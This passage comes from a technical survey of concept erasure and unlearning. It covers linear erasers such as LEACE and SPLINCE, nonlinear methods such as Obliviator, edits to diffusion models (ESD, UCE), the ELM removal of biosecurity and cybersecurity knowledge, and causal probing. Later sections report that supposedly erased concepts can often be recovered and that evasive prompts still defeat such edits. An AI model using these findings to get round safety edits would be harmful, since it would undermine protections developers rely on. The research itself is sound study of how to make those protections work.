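TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, erases information about the tube within each diagnosis. Let $c_0$ be the covariance between the embedding and the tube among patients without a collapsed lung, and $c_1$ the same covariance among patients with one. TC-LEACE uses the LEACE formula, except that $P$ projects onto the span of the whitened $c_0$ and $c_1$, so it removes up to two directions instead of one. The hospital needs diagnosis and tube labels to fit the eraser, but can then apply the same transformation to every embedding without them.

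This eraser deliberately leaves some information about the tube. If $E'$ is the erased embedding, $Z$ the tube, $W$ the diagnosis, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ the shares of patients with a tube among those with and without a collapsed lung, then on the fitting data

$$\mathrm{Cov}(E',Z) = (\rho_1-\rho_0)\,\mathrm{Cov}(E',W).$$

The remaining linear signal for the tube is proportional to the signal for the diagnosis. The table shows AUCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. Each AUC is from the better of two attackers, a linear classifier and a small neural network, unless otherwise marked.

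| What a model predicts | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The attack on LEACE's embeddings scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886, so an auditor who compared the two would pass the embeddings. Yet the attacker could still infer the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE leaked about as much within each diagnosis and did a quarter as much harm to the linear classifier as LEACE did, but it allowed better guesses about the tube over the whole population.

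This exchange suits the hospital, which has authorised the diagnosis and whatever follows from it. But an employer who erases gender from job applications may want men and women to get the same average score, even if their qualifications differ on average, which calls for erasure over the whole population. He and colleagues compare the employer's aim to demographic parity, which requires equal outcomes across groups, and the hospital's to equalised odds, which requires equal outcomes among people with the same true label.

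As in the invented example, LEACE worsened the detection of collapsed lungs mainly in treated patients. Before erasure, the linear classifier distinguished patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube from patients with neither at an AUC of 0.949, probably because it used the tube as a clue. LEACE reduced this AUC to 0.614, but reduced the AUC for untreated collapsed lungs only from 0.886 to 0.808.

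Much of the leakage in the table is nonlinear, and the theorem is about linear signals, so the size of the leakage doesn't confirm it. A follow-up experiment tests the theorem more directly. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same embeddings that were to be released, a linear attacker still reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but only 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The medical evidence also comes from one pair of attributes, and each test set had only 34 images that showed a tube but no collapsed lung.

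One older defence made tube status easier to detect. It subtracts the average difference associated with the tube from each embedding, using the patient's actual tube status. Part of that difference comes from the diagnosis, so the subtraction adds a new difference between patients who have the same diagnosis but differ in tube status. Compared with no erasure, it raised a neural network's conditional AUC by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the image model.

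### Tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes

To vary the strength of the association, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". In each of 85 pairs of attributes, they treated one as the task and the other as the secret, with $|\beta|$ ranging from 0 to 0.684. They tested four image models. After LEACE, the conditional AUC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, so 92 to 97 percent of the original leakage above chance remained. Most of the remaining leakage was again nonlinear. With embeddings from CLIP, one of the four models, a linear attacker that knew the task label averaged 0.579 across all pairs and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third.

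TC-LEACE helped only where the association was strong. LEACE's main harm to linear classifiers was a loss on comparisons between people who differ in the hidden attribute. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of this loss in the third of pairs with the strongest association. It made almost no difference in the middle third and did very slightly worse than LEACE in the bottom third, where removing a second direction brings no benefit. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. A custodian can estimate the loss from LEACE before choosing, because a formula based on the unerased embeddings explained 92 to 96 percent of its variation between pairs.

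### SPLINCE

SPLINCE also uses task labels, but keeps erasure over the whole population. Holstege and colleagues look for the matrix $P$ that changes the representations least under two constraints:

$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{xz}$ and $\Sigma_{xy}$ are the representation's covariances with the concept and the task label. The first constraint guarantees linear guardedness, and the second preserves the directions in which the representation varies with the task. A solution exists only if the two covariances don't share a direction, since $P$ can't both delete and preserve it.

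The two-dimensional example used for LEACE shows the price. There the concept's covariance points along $(1, 0.5)$, and the vectors have covariance matrix $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. Suppose the task's covariance points along $(1,0)$. SPLINCE must send the first direction to zero and leave the second unchanged, which gives

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

LEACE would shrink and tilt $(1,0)$, moving it to $(0.5,-0.25)$. But SPLINCE's expected squared change is 5, which is twice LEACE's 2.5 and equal to the change from deleting everything. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE prioritizes the task over keeping changes small and sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

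SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same direction, so classifiers retrained on their outputs without a weight penalty again make the same predictions. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 in AUC. Their theorem also applies to SPLINCE, so a representation that is guarded over the whole population and keeps its task signal must leak the concept within at least one diagnosis.

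SPLINCE can help when the classifier is retrained with a weight penalty. Holstege and colleagues erased gender from biographies and retrained a penalised classifier to recognise professors. As they strengthened the association between gender and profession in the training data, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE in both overall and worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier does worst.

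SPLINCE was applied to the last layer of Llama models to remove stereotypes but keep factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.85 and SPLINCE to 0.79, where 1 would mean no effect. The factor for factual gender, originally 15.7, fell to 12.1 with LEACE and rose to 24.3 with SPLINCE. SPLINCE therefore kept the factual signal, but preserving a covariance didn't preserve the model's behaviour, since the model now relied on factual gender more than before.

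### When a curve separates the groups

None of these methods guards against nonlinear predictors. Suppose one group's vectors fall equally often on the four points $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$, and the other's on $(\pm3,0)$ and $(0,\pm3)$. Both groups have mean zero, so the representation already satisfies linear guardedness and LEACE would leave every vector unchanged. But a circle of radius 2 centered at the origin separates the groups, and a small neural network can learn that boundary.

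Nonlinear guardedness requires that no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can predict the attribute from the representation better than a constant guess, which means the two are statistically independent. One approach is to add nonlinear features, such as the squared distance from the origin, and erase the attribute linearly in the larger space. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, argue that this stops only predictors that are linear in the chosen features, so a predictor that combines the features nonlinearly can still succeed.

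Their method, Obliviator, measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For $n$ examples, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ contains the similarity between every pair of representations, $L$ the similarity between their labels, and $H$ subtracts the averages. If two groups are equally large and $L$ is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, HSIC is a quarter of the difference between the average similarity within groups and the average similarity across them.

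In the circle example, if the similarity of two points at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/2}$, it averages 0.359 within groups and 0.037 across them, so HSIC is 0.080. The dot product detects only linear dependence, and using it as the similarity makes both averages zero. With a suitable similarity measure, such as the exponential one, HSIC over the full distribution is zero exactly when the representation and the label are independent.

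### How Obliviator removes nonlinear dependence

Obliviator works in rounds:

1. It trains a small neural network to transform the current vectors $X_i$ into new vectors $Z$. With $S$ for the unwanted attribute, $X$ for the original representation and $Y$ for the task label, the network minimises

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S) - \tau_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X) - \tau_i\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X_i) - \tau_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Y).$$

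2. It then searches for functions of $Z$ that vary strongly with $X$, $X_i$ and $Y$ but have zero covariance with the attribute. An eigenvalue problem gives these functions, and their values become the vectors for the next round.
3. It trains a new network on those vectors and repeats both steps until attackers do little better than always guessing the larger group.

The weights $\tau$ determine how much each kind of information counts. If no task labels are available, Obliviator omits the last term and relies on $X$ and $X_i$ to preserve the information the task needs. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network on the same objective instead of working in rounds, the accuracy of gender prediction fell at first and then levelled off above chance.

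Each erasure method was tested with three neural networks and seven support vector machines, another kind of nonlinear classifier, trained to predict the erased attribute. The reported result is from the most successful classifier. On three datasets of biographies and tweets, with a BERT model finetuned for the task, the best earlier methods left the attribute predictable at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator reduced this to chance.

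### Curves of protection against usefulness

Because Obliviator works gradually, Akbari and colleagues could plot how much task accuracy was lost with each gain in protection. One experiment used happy and sad tweets written in African-American or Standard American English. The dataset treats dialect as a proxy for race. The researchers varied the share of happy tweets in African-American English and reversed the proportions for sad tweets. The table shows sentiment accuracy.

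| Accuracy of predicting race | 50% of happy tweets | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Reduced to 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| Reduced to 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| Reduced to 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

Protection lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in the balanced data and by almost 15 points in the most skewed data. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to skewed samples, which give a poor estimate of the true dependence. But some loss may be unavoidable. If the test tweets are as skewed as those in the last column, where sentiment and race have a $\beta$ of 0.6, even a classifier with perfect information can be right at most 70 percent of the time when its answers must be independent of race.

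How much accuracy is lost to erasure also depends on how a model arranges information. When Obliviator had profession labels, erasing gender from the representations of biographies in DeepSeek's seven-billion-weight model only mildly reduced accuracy at predicting profession. The loss was larger with BERT. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a model has learned and not necessarily a link in the real world. Their conclusion holds for the difference between the models, but an association in the data still limits what any eraser can preserve.

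Transforming a model's representations before erasure can also reduce the harm to other concepts. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measured how much erasing one concept harms the prediction of another, then trained a transformation to reduce that harm. Existing erasers gave worst-group accuracy about 22 points higher on average when applied after the transformation, with comparable leakage.

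### Guarantees from an autoencoder

Akbari and colleagues concede that Obliviator has no guarantee of finding the best possible erasure. In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a method with a stronger theoretical basis. An encoder $e$ turns the representation $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder $d$ reconstructs $x$ from the code and the concept label $c$. Training minimises

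$$\|x - d(e(x),c)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,c),$$

averaged over the data. The decoder receives the concept separately, so the code can omit it without making reconstruction harder. The code is the erased representation.

The guarantee uses entropy $H$, which measures uncertainty, and mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If the code $Z$ is independent of the concept $C$, then

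$$I(X;Z) = H(X\mid C) - H(X\mid Z,C).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the eraser. The second is zero if the decoder reconstructs $X$ perfectly. A code that meets both conditions therefore retains as much information about $X$ as any code independent of the concept can.

The theory assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth preserving, which is false for the chest tube and the diagnosis. It also requires perfect reconstruction and independence in the whole population, not just in a sample. Training doesn't ensure either. Simai and colleagues tested independence on new tweets by shuffling the labels to see how large HSIC would be by chance. With samples of 1,000 tweets, they detected no dependence. With 5,000, they detected it in 13 of 20 samples on one task and 10 of 20 on another, so a small amount of information remained.

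In a simulation where the concept depended increasingly on one part of the content, the code still hid the concept and lost information only about that part. In practice, the method also preserved more than Obliviator did. On BERT's representations of the biographies, when gender accuracy was about 56 percent (always guessing the larger group gives 53.7 percent), the new method kept profession accuracy at about 74 percent, compared with 56 percent for Obliviator without profession labels and 61 percent with them. On one of the tweet tasks, the new method only matched the version of Obliviator that used task labels.

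The decoder also allows steering, which changes a concept instead of removing it. Decoding a woman's biography with the label "male" should give the representation of an otherwise identical man's biography. A gender classifier trained on the original BERT representations assigned the intended gender to 99.9 percent of the converted representations, but shifting one group's mean to match the other's worked equally well.

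Steering is harder during text generation because reconstruction errors accumulate from word to word. Simai and colleagues therefore kept the model's own representation and added only the difference between the decoder's outputs for the new and old labels. With Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the average toxicity score of continuations from 0.163 to 0.074 but slightly reduced fluency.

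## Removing a concept from what a model generates

LEACE and similar methods remove a concept from a vector that another program then uses. A generative model is harder to edit because it rebuilds a concept over many layers and steps, so it can still generate the concept after the concept is removed from one vector.

Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, starts from random noise and removes it gradually, typically in 50 steps, until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which cross-attention layers use at every step to add content to the picture. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes these text vectors from the activations they produce during denoising, which also depend on the unfinished picture. Other layers depend on the prompt only indirectly. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*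 (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars and found that these layers contributed features of a car whether or not the prompt contained the word "car". In a language model, too, the output feeds back into the model, as each word it writes becomes part of its next input.

Removal has to be judged by the model's output. The model shouldn't produce the concept, even when the user rewords the request, and it should still produce neighbouring concepts. When a prompt mentions the removed concept, generated text should still be fluent and generated images realistic.

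### Erased Stable Diffusion

The method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), uses the model's own knowledge of a concept to train it away from that concept. If $P^*$ is the original model's distribution over images $x$, and $c$ is the concept, the edited model should follow

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P^*(x)}{P^*(c\mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

Images that the original model associates strongly with $c$ become less likely, and $\eta$ sets how much less. By Bayes' rule, $P^*(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $P^*(x\mid c)/P^*(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

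$$\nabla\log P_{\text{new}}(x) = \nabla\log P^*(x) - \eta\,\big[\nabla\log P^*(x\mid c) - \nabla\log P^*(x)\big].$$

A diffusion model doesn't compute these gradients directly, but the noise it predicts at each step is a rescaled version of them. Let $\epsilon^*(x_t,c)$ be the original model's prediction for the unfinished image $x_t$ with the concept as the prompt, and $\epsilon^*(x_t)$ its prediction with an empty prompt. The training target for the edited model is then

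$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t,c) \;\to\; \epsilon^*(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon^*(x_t,c) - \epsilon^*(x_t)\big].$$

Suppose that, for one entry of the image, the original model predicts 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". With $\eta = 1$, the target is −0.1, which is as far below 0.2 as 0.5 is above it.

Training needs only the concept's name. The researchers generated a partly denoised image with the model they were editing, then ran a frozen copy of the original model on it with and without the name as a prompt. They used the two outputs to compute a target and adjusted the edited model's weights to bring its output closer to that target. They repeated this 1,000 times. For artists' styles, they trained only the cross-attention layers, so that the erasure depends on the prompt naming the artist. For nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it,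 they trained the other layers. When they trained those other layers to erase Van Gogh's style, parts of it also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles.

On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the original model generated 796 images with exposed body parts, while the edited model generated 134. Raising the erasure strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83 to 92 percent, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects from 7 to 34 percent.

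Whole classes of objects were harder to remove cleanly. On average across ten classes, erasing one reduced a classifier's accuracy on that class from 78 to 13 percent, but also reduced its accuracy on the other nine from 78 to 63 percent. Erasing "church" mostly removed the crosses and left the buildings, so the classifier still recognised 54 percent of the images as churches.

### Editing what the prompt contributes

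Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, needs no training. Each cross-attention layer has one matrix that turns a text vector into a key, which determines where in the picture a word applies, and another that turns it into a value, which determines what the word adds. UCE replaces each such matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ with the solution of

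$$\min_W \sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2.$$

$E$ lists the concepts to erase, each with a replacement $c_i^*$, and $P$ lists the concepts to preserve. For example, the replacement for the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan can be "art". The objective is the same as MEMIT's for a single matrix, except that the editor chooses the concepts to preserve instead of sampling them from ordinary text. The formula takes less than a minute to apply and can erase many concepts at once. Image quality stayed close to the original with up to about 100 artists erased. By 500 it had collapsed, and FID, which measures the distance from real images, had risen from about 15 to 72.

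ESD can edit any layer to change the model's predictions during denoising. UCE changes only how the model processes the prompt, so what the other layers have learned about the concept remains.

### Erasure of Language Memory

For text, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted the idea behind ESD. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), trains a model to respond as if it lacked the knowledge. It compares the model's predictions after two introductions, one presenting the text as the work of an expert in the subject ($c_-$) and the other as the work of a novice ($c_+$). The target probability of the next token $x_t$ is

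$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}.$$

In a made-up example with two possible next words, the model normally gives a technical term a probability of 0.6 and a vague word 0.4. After the expert introduction the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and after the novice one they are 0.2 and 0.8. With $\eta = 1$, the technical term gets a weight of $0.6\times0.25 = 0.15$ and the vague word gets $0.4\times4 = 1.6$. The technical term's target probability is therefore about 9 percent.

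The researchers trained low-rank adapters in the early layers to match this target on texts about the subject and the original model on other texts. Smaller models trained this way wrote gibberish when asked about the erased subject, so the researchers added a third term for them, which trains the model on passages generated from the target distribution.

The main test used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. Guessing would score 25 percent. The comparison method, RMU, pushes a model's activations towards random vectors when the model processes the unwanted subject. The last column gives the perplexity of the edited model's answers about the subject, which measures how unpredictable the answers are to a second model. Lower perplexity is better.

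| Model | Biosecurity (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | General knowledge (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| with RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| with ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| with RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| with ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 3.2 |
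| with ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 | 4.8 |

ELM brought scores on the erased subjects close to chance and lowered general-knowledge scores by about two points. It was less thorough with the Harry Potter novels, where Llama-2-7B's score on a four-option test fell from 66 to 38 percent.

Perplexity is a weak measure of fluency because repetitive text is easy to predict. One variant that the researchers tried answered a sample question by repeating a meaningless word, yet its average perplexity was 9.5, better than ELM's 11.0 in the same comparison. ELM's sample answer was grammatical but made little sense, which the researchers acknowledge sometimes happens. They also found some loss of performance on subjects close to the erased ones.

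### Newer tests of removal

These were good results for 2023 and 2024, but most of the test prompts named the concept or followed a fixed format. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested erasure on 206 concepts, with prompts that either named the concept or only described it. For example, a model with "dog" erased might be asked for a loyal companion with a wagging tail. They also checked whether the edited models could still draw the concepts most similar to the erased one. The table gives some of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, including those for MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with low-rank adapters.

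| Method | Object absent when named (%) | Object absent when described at length (%) | Similar objects kept (%) | Similar art styles kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5.7 | 23.2 | 94.5 | 68.7 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 20.0 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 73.8 | 86.0 | 30.2 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 70.5 | 79.4 | 58.1 |

MACE almost always removed an object that the prompt named, but the edited model still produced the object about three times in ten when the prompt described it in detail instead. For art styles, MACE scored above 90 percent on removal when the prompt described the style, but the unedited model already scored 89 percent because it seldom produced a recognisable style from a description alone.

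In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) worked with larger and more recent models than Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method, BLOCK, replaces the layer that passes text information to the image generator with a trained copy whose internal features are easier to separate. It then redirects the features active for the concept so that they produce the output for an empty prompt.

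Their scores for removing styles need a baseline because newer models often fail to produce a requested style even without an edit. The first column below is calculated from how often a classifier recognised the requested style in the unedited models' images.

| Model | Style absent, no edit (%) | UCE (%) | BLOCK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37.9 | 61.8 | 69.6 |
| Flux | 68.2 | 67.4 | 88.6 |
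| Infinity-2B | 61.2 | 68.6 | 86.8 |
| Infinity-8B | 36.8 | 76.8 | 85.4 |

On Flux, UCE apparently removed nothing on average. BLOCK did better on all four models, though on Stable Diffusion 3.5 the style survived in 30 percent of images. When the researchers removed up to ten styles one after another, UCE deteriorated sharply, much as a language model does after repeated fact edits, while BLOCK declined gradually. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, prompts designed to evade the edit still succeeded 25 percent of the time against BLOCK, compared with 58 percent on the unedited model.

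Tests of language models have similar gaps. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that existing benchmarks miss both knowledge that returns when a question is reworded or asked indirectly and damage to unrelated knowledge. A test has to ask about the limited set of facts to be forgotten in many different ways, while the facts to be retained include all the others. Models also increasingly work with search, stored memory and other agents. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that testing the model alone can't establish that such a system has lost the information, or that later updates won't restore it.

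### Deletion or suppression

Several later studies have recovered supposedly erased content from edited models, including models edited with ESD and UCE. Gandikota and colleagues were therefore too optimistic when they wrote in 2023 that ESD removes a concept permanently and that users couldn't circumvent it even with access to the weights.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between edits that might steer generation away from a concept the model could still draw and edits that might make images of the concept unlikely however the model is steered. ESD and UCE mostly worked in the first way. Methods closer to the second resisted recovery of the concept better, though they still failed some of the tests, and they did more damage to images of other concepts. A classifier recognised 75 percent of images of unrelated concepts after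 erasure with UCE, compared with 53 percent after STEREO, one of the most resistant methods.

Shi, Wei and colleagues audited six erasure methods in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026). They could often restore objects and nudity, but most artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos rarely came back. Their test supplies some information about the concept from the original model, so a restored image doesn't prove that the edited weights still contained all of it. A failed attempt doesn't prove deletion either, because another test might succeed.

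The same uncertainty affects language models. Linear classifiers trained on the activations of a model edited with ELM could barely identify the right answers to multiple-choice questions, which is a stricter test than asking the model those questions. But nonlinear information could remain, and the researchers warn that undetected knowledge could create a false sense of security. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, argue that tests of a model's output can't distinguish deletion from suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies most gradient-based methods as suppressing behaviour and calls true forgetting an open challenge.

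Suppression is still useful in many settings. If a company runs the model itself and users can only type ordinary prompts, an edit that blocks the usual ways of eliciting a concept may be enough. Such an edit offers much less protection once the weights are public, and no edit changes copies of the original model that people already have. The ELM researchers recommend unlearning as one safeguard among several. Developers can also train the model on false documents to overwrite dangerous knowledge, but it is again unclear what the model retains.

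A more thorough approach is to keep the material out of the training data, but this can work only as well as the filter. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained for 150,000 GPU-hours on data filtered to remove explicit images, yet it produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 134 for a model edited with ESD on the same prompts. A better filter might have reduced that number, but developers can't repeat such training whenever someone objects to another concept. The UCE researchers add that filtering can introduce new biases or expose other unwanted content.

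### The overlap with machine unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen particular training data. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes retraining without those data as the gold standard, though this takes too much computation for large language models. Researchers can approximate that standard in small experiments. In the TOFU benchmark, for example, they train models on facts about invented authors, then compare an edited model with one trained without some of those facts.

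Concept erasure often uses the same methods but has no such reference. A model may learn nudity or an artist's style from a large and unknown part of its training data, so nobody can say exactly which images to leave out. It might also reconstruct a concept from related material that no one asked to remove. Deleting a person's records and deleting an ability therefore need different tests, even when researchers call both unlearning.

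### Removing one artist and keeping the movement

Suppose a developer wants to stop an image generator from imitating Van Gogh but keep post-impressionism, his movement. A simplified UCE edit shows how the choice of replacement affects other painters. Let the first coordinate of a text vector represent features shared across the movement, and the second represent features associated with Van Gogh. The movement is $(1,0)$, Van Gogh is $(1,1)$, and a related painter whom the developer forgot to list is $(1,0.5)$. Before the edit, the matrix leaves every vector unchanged.

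If the developer preserves the movement and replaces Van Gogh with generic "art" at $(0.2,0)$, the new matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit keeps the movement at $(1,0)$ but moves the unlisted painter to $(0.6,0)$, so this painter loses 40 percent of the shared style. Replacing Van Gogh with the movement changes the −0.8 to zero. The painter then keeps all of the shared style but still loses whatever resembled Van Gogh in particular. Adding more painters to the preservation list helps only until the requirements conflict.

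Real styles are harder to separate. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) copied cross-attention layers from an edited model into the original model, one at a time, to see which produced the erasure. The most important layer accounted for 21 percent of the effect for artists' styles, 26 percent for objects and 72 percent for celebrities. They also measured damage to equal numbers of near, intermediate and distant concepts. Near concepts suffered 34 or 35 percent of the total damage from erasing a style, depending on the measure, and 39 to 41 percent from erasing an object. Damage from erasing a style was spread almost evenly, so protecting a list of similar painters would cover only part of what is at risk.

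People don't agree on the boundaries of a style either. In a study of ESD, 13 participants saw five works by a contemporary artist and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that another image was by the same person. Genuine works averaged 3.85, the original model's imitations 3.21 and real works by a similar artist 3.16. Images made after ESD had erased the artist's style averaged 1.12. By these ratings, an edit could leave part of a style in place and still produce images that look no closer to the artist's work than a similar artist's do.

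The developer also has to decide what pictures should look like once Van Gogh's style is removed. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), the labels for classifying pictures after the removal include other painters, post-impressionist art, sunflowers, wheat fields and cypress trees. A shift towards post-impressionist art would be acceptable here, since the model is meant to keep the movement. The model should also still generate sunflowers, which aren't specific to Van Gogh, but it should not reproduce his brushwork, whatever scene the prompt asks for.

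## Removing a concept to see whether a prediction depends on it

Concept erasure can also be used temporarily, as an experiment. Suppose a network predicts people's professions from their biographies, and a probe can read gender from its representations. The network may or may not use that information. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) describe a strong form of the assumption behind probing, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can predict it. They add that a very flexible probe can memorise the right answers whatever model it is applied to. Even a simple probe shows only that the information is available. To find out whether the network uses it, a researcher can remove the information and see whether the predictions change.

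### Training a copy to forget

If a classifier rates articles about a certain politician as negative, the rating may depend on the politician or on the hostile adjectives writers use about them. Comparing articles with and without the politician can't separate these two effects. Changing only the person each article is about would separate them, but this is hard to do. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) changes the model's representation of the text instead of the text itself.

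They continue training a copy of BERT with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{control}} - \lambda L_{\text{concept}}.$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is the error on BERT's ordinary training tasks, such as filling in hidden words. $L_{\text{concept}}$ is the error of a classifier trained to predict the concept being studied, and the minus sign means that training adjusts BERT's weights to make this classifier fail. $L_{\text{control}}$ is the error on a related concept that the copy should retain. In a study of gender, for example, the copy should lose information about gender but keep information about race.

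The researchers then train one classifier on the original representations and another on the copy's. If these give class $l$ the probabilities $p_l(x)$ and $p'_l(x)$, the estimated effect over $n$ test texts is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_l \big|p_l(x_i)-p'_l(x_i)\big|.$$

If the probabilities for three classes change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect for that text is 0.6.

To check the estimates, Feder and colleagues used templates to build 33,738 sentences, each expressing a mood. In a sentence like "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", they could change the gender by substituting "Dan" and "he", or the race that the name suggests by substituting "Nia". The average change in the original classifier's output after such a substitution gives the true effect. They also varied how strongly gender or race was associated with mood in the data.

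| Concept | Association with mood | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Almost none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Weak | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| Gender | Stronger | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | Almost none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Weak | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| Race | Stronger | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were always within 0.04 of the true effect. Erasure with INLP, the iterative projection method, exaggerated every effect. Feder and colleagues suggest this is because INLP doesn't protect the control concepts.

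CausaLM is less reliable when the true effect is small. In the balanced data, it estimated the effect of race at 0.046, more than three times the true figure. The estimate uses absolute differences, which can't cancel out, so any chance difference between the two trained classifiers adds to it. The estimate and the true effect also differ slightly in meaning, since the true effect comes from replacing one gender with another, while CausaLM removes gender altogether. Template sentences are also an easier case than ordinary text, where someone has to decide which related concepts to protect.

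### Amnesic probing and its two controls

CausaLM retrains the network, so its results come from a modified copy rather than the original. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) left BERT's weights unchanged and used INLP to erase grammatical properties from its activations, then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. In their main experiment, the input included the word to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy before erasure was high, at 94 percent.

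Any change to the activations may reduce accuracy, so the experiments include two controls. One removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. The other restores the erased label by attaching a code for it, such as the correct part of speech, to each altered vector and retraining the layer that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the drop.

| Property erased | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) | After restoring the label (%) |
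|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |

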